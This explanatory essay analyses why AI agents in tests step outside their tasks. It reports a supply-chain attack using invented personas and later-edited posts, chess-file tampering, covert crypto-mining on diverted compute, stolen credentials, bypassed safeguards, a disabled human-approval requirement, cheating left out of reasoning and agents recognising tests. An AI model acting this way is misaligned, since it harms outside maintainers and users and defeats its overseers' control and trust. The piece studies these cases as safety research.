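Most of the actions in the table belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so they were less independent than they look. The agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people rely on so that they run the attacker's code. It proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to support the change and pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.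 The volunteer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to solve the challenge. If so, it was trying to use outside resources: other people's software and computers, and the approval of the person who controlled them. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. These stayed on the internet after its run ended, and agents in later runs found and used them.

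Researchers can study this behaviour without endangering anyone by simulating the outside world as well. In September 2026 AISI reported that in such simulations GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks fit the same path through outside resources, and the simulations show that the July case wasn't isolated.

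### Chess files and diverted computers

An earlier experiment concerned only the scoring process. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave language models access to a computer and told them to win a game against a powerful chess engine. Some of the models altered the file that stored the position, which gave them a winning game without having to outplay the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about 37 percent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11 percent. The path is short:

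altered file → position on the board → recorded win

The boundary was less clear here than in ExploitGym, because a model could take the instruction to win as permission to do anything that produced a win. However, two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cheated only when the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work, as one would expect if a model looks for another method when it thinks the ordinary one will fail.

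One case fits the theory of resource-seeking poorly, though at first sight it resembles the theory more than any other. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of a coding agent called ROME. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the researchers' servers. They traced it to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside machine and used computing capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instruction to do this, and the tasks didn't require it.

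The diversion of computing power is well documented, but the paper doesn't show that ROME was collecting resources to raise its score. Money is useful for almost any goal, but cryptocurrency could have raised the score only if the agent had spent it on something that helped with the task before the run ended. The paper reports no such purchase. The researchers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools.

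### How often agents leave the task

Incidents attract attention because they are unusual, so they don't tell us how common the behaviour is. In July 2026 AISI looked for cheating in its security tests more generally, which covers exploiting the task or its surroundings as well as attacking outsiders. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, although nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder lists how often:

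| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 percent (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 percent |

AISI detected no cheating in 86 to 92 percent of the runs. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. This finding is compatible with the idea that stronger agents have more reason to act outside the task, because a stronger agent also solves more tasks by permitted means and then has less to gain from cheating.

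How Astra compares with earlier OpenAI models depends on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, with 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. In some of its cases, Astra used a password-like credential to read workplace messages, got around a safeguard on a live system, or switched off the requirement for a person to approve its actions. Despite having fewer flags, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, however, Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models. None of these results is therefore a general measure of how well a model stays inside its task.

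The July incidents at OpenAI and AISI both happened in tests without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. METR didn't investigate this claim, but thinks filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Switching off a filter makes an action possible but doesn't explain why an agent tries it, since any reason the agent had would also have applied with the filter on.

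### Were the agents seeking a higher score?

If the instrumental explanation is right, these agents were pursuing a high score and treated the outside world as a means to it. Some of the reasoning that METR found supports this directly. One agent had prepared an experiment that would reveal how the scorer ran but could also disrupt the scoring of its own task. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the experiment could help only if its flag was wrong, which it considered less than 5 percent likely, and that the risk of ruining its result was perhaps more than 20 percent. It then deleted the experiment. We would expect this calculation from an agent that crosses a boundary only when the possible gain outweighs the risk.

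Some other agents instead volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the result. In one kind of experiment, an agent tried to take down its own target program to see whether a doctored version would replace it. If this failed, the agent couldn't get the original back. An agent that cares only about its own score gains nothing by volunteering, because it stops running before anyone can help it in return.

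The volunteers often gave up little. Many thought their own runs were already lost, because the record showed that they had seen the flag too early. But having little to lose isn't a reason to help. METR saw very few explicit trades, and several agents described their actions as altruistic. They could have had a selfish reason if they reasoned evidentially, as in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, but the reasoning METR quotes is mostly about helping peers. Either these agents cared about more than their own tasks, or they were following a habit of cooperation.

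Some agents also held back where an agent pursuing only a high score probably wouldn't have. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it considered that unethical. A third found a way to send emails and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset, but hesitated because this might be manipulative. It asked the other agents for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan. These were rare exceptions. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it.

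### Confusion about where the task ends

A simpler explanation is that some agents didn't know they had left the task. Designers set the boundary of a domain in advance, but an agent has to infer it from the prompt and what it can see. If it believes the whole internet is part of the exercise, it will also think the real people it encounters there are part of the domain.

This explanation fits four incidents that Anthropic reviewed in 2026. Its Claude models were taking security tests, and the prompt told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The partner's setup had connected them to the real internet by mistake. To look for similar cases, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were similarly severe or worse.

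AISI's case is less clear. Errors in some of its prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went beyond the task even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because it had assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction. Nor could AISI establish when the agent realised that it was acting in the real world. The agent tried to hide what it had done, but that doesn't settle the question, since an agent playing an attacker in a simulation would do the same.

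Confusion about the task's limits explains very little of the Hugging Face attack. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and others made similar remarks. METR used its tools to examine samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task.

### Habits from training

An agent might also do something because it worked in training, without considering whether it will work now. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the break-in first emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since then. One added that OpenAI had trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which would help explain why so many agents took on assignments from strangers and made sacrifices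 for the group.

It would also explain why the agents often had no clear idea of how Hugging Face could help them. The agent that completed the most important step in the attack reasoned that there might be useful records on the servers, and that even if not, it had plenty of budget left and could help others. A rational agent might explore for those reasons if looking takes little effort and the information could be valuable, but so might an agent that has learned to look around whenever it is stuck.

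It is hard to tell whether an agent acts from habit or for gain, because training reinforces habits that led to gains. As in Christiano's example of Q-learning, the incentive may be visible only if we include the training process in the analysis. Perhaps none of the agents at Hugging Face would have worked out from scratch that outside information can raise a score, but training may have rewarded earlier models for finding such information.

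### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Experiments can separate them if researchers change one feature of a test at a time and see whether the agents still go outside. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to the test | The agent seeks a higher score | The agent misunderstands the boundary | The agent follows a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task easy by the permitted route | Mostly stops | May continue | Continues |
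| State the boundary clearly and say that the outside is real | Continues if it still expects to gain | Stops | Continues |
| Convince the agent that nothing outside can change its score | Stops | Stops, if it was after the score | Continues |
| Replace familiar tools with new ones that work equally well | Continues | Continues | Mostly stops |

The published cases cover only parts of such an experiment. The hint that made older models cheat at chess resembles the first row in reverse, and it supports the score-seeking explanation. AISI's runs with correct instructions also belong in the first row, but the agent carried on in those runs, which is evidence against the simplest version of score-seeking. The Hugging Face agents come close to the second row because they knew about the boundary and crossed it anyway. Their case doesn't test the third row, because they didn't know that nothing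 outside could raise their scores once they had the flags.

Reading the agents' reasoning is quicker than running new experiments, but less reliable. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. METR's list of motives came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a copy of one of the models that took part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it sometimes lied. METR also couldn't test the main model with different prompts, because OpenAI had cut off researchers' access to it after the incident.

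Training records could show whether a habit existed before the test and what had rewarded it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover these questions. Evidence that earlier models had earned higher rewards through message boards and break-ins would support habit as an explanation. Habit would be a poor explanation if an agent took up a kind of opportunity that had never come up in training, then dropped it on learning that it couldn't help with its task.

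The same caution applies to the agents that stayed inside their tasks. They may have had an incentive to leave but judged that leaving wasn't worth it, or never noticed the route. An agent might also behave well because it recognises a test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an agent called OpenClaw, which ran in a sealed-off environment on AISI's research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. OpenAI said that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should weigh that absence together with the evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested.
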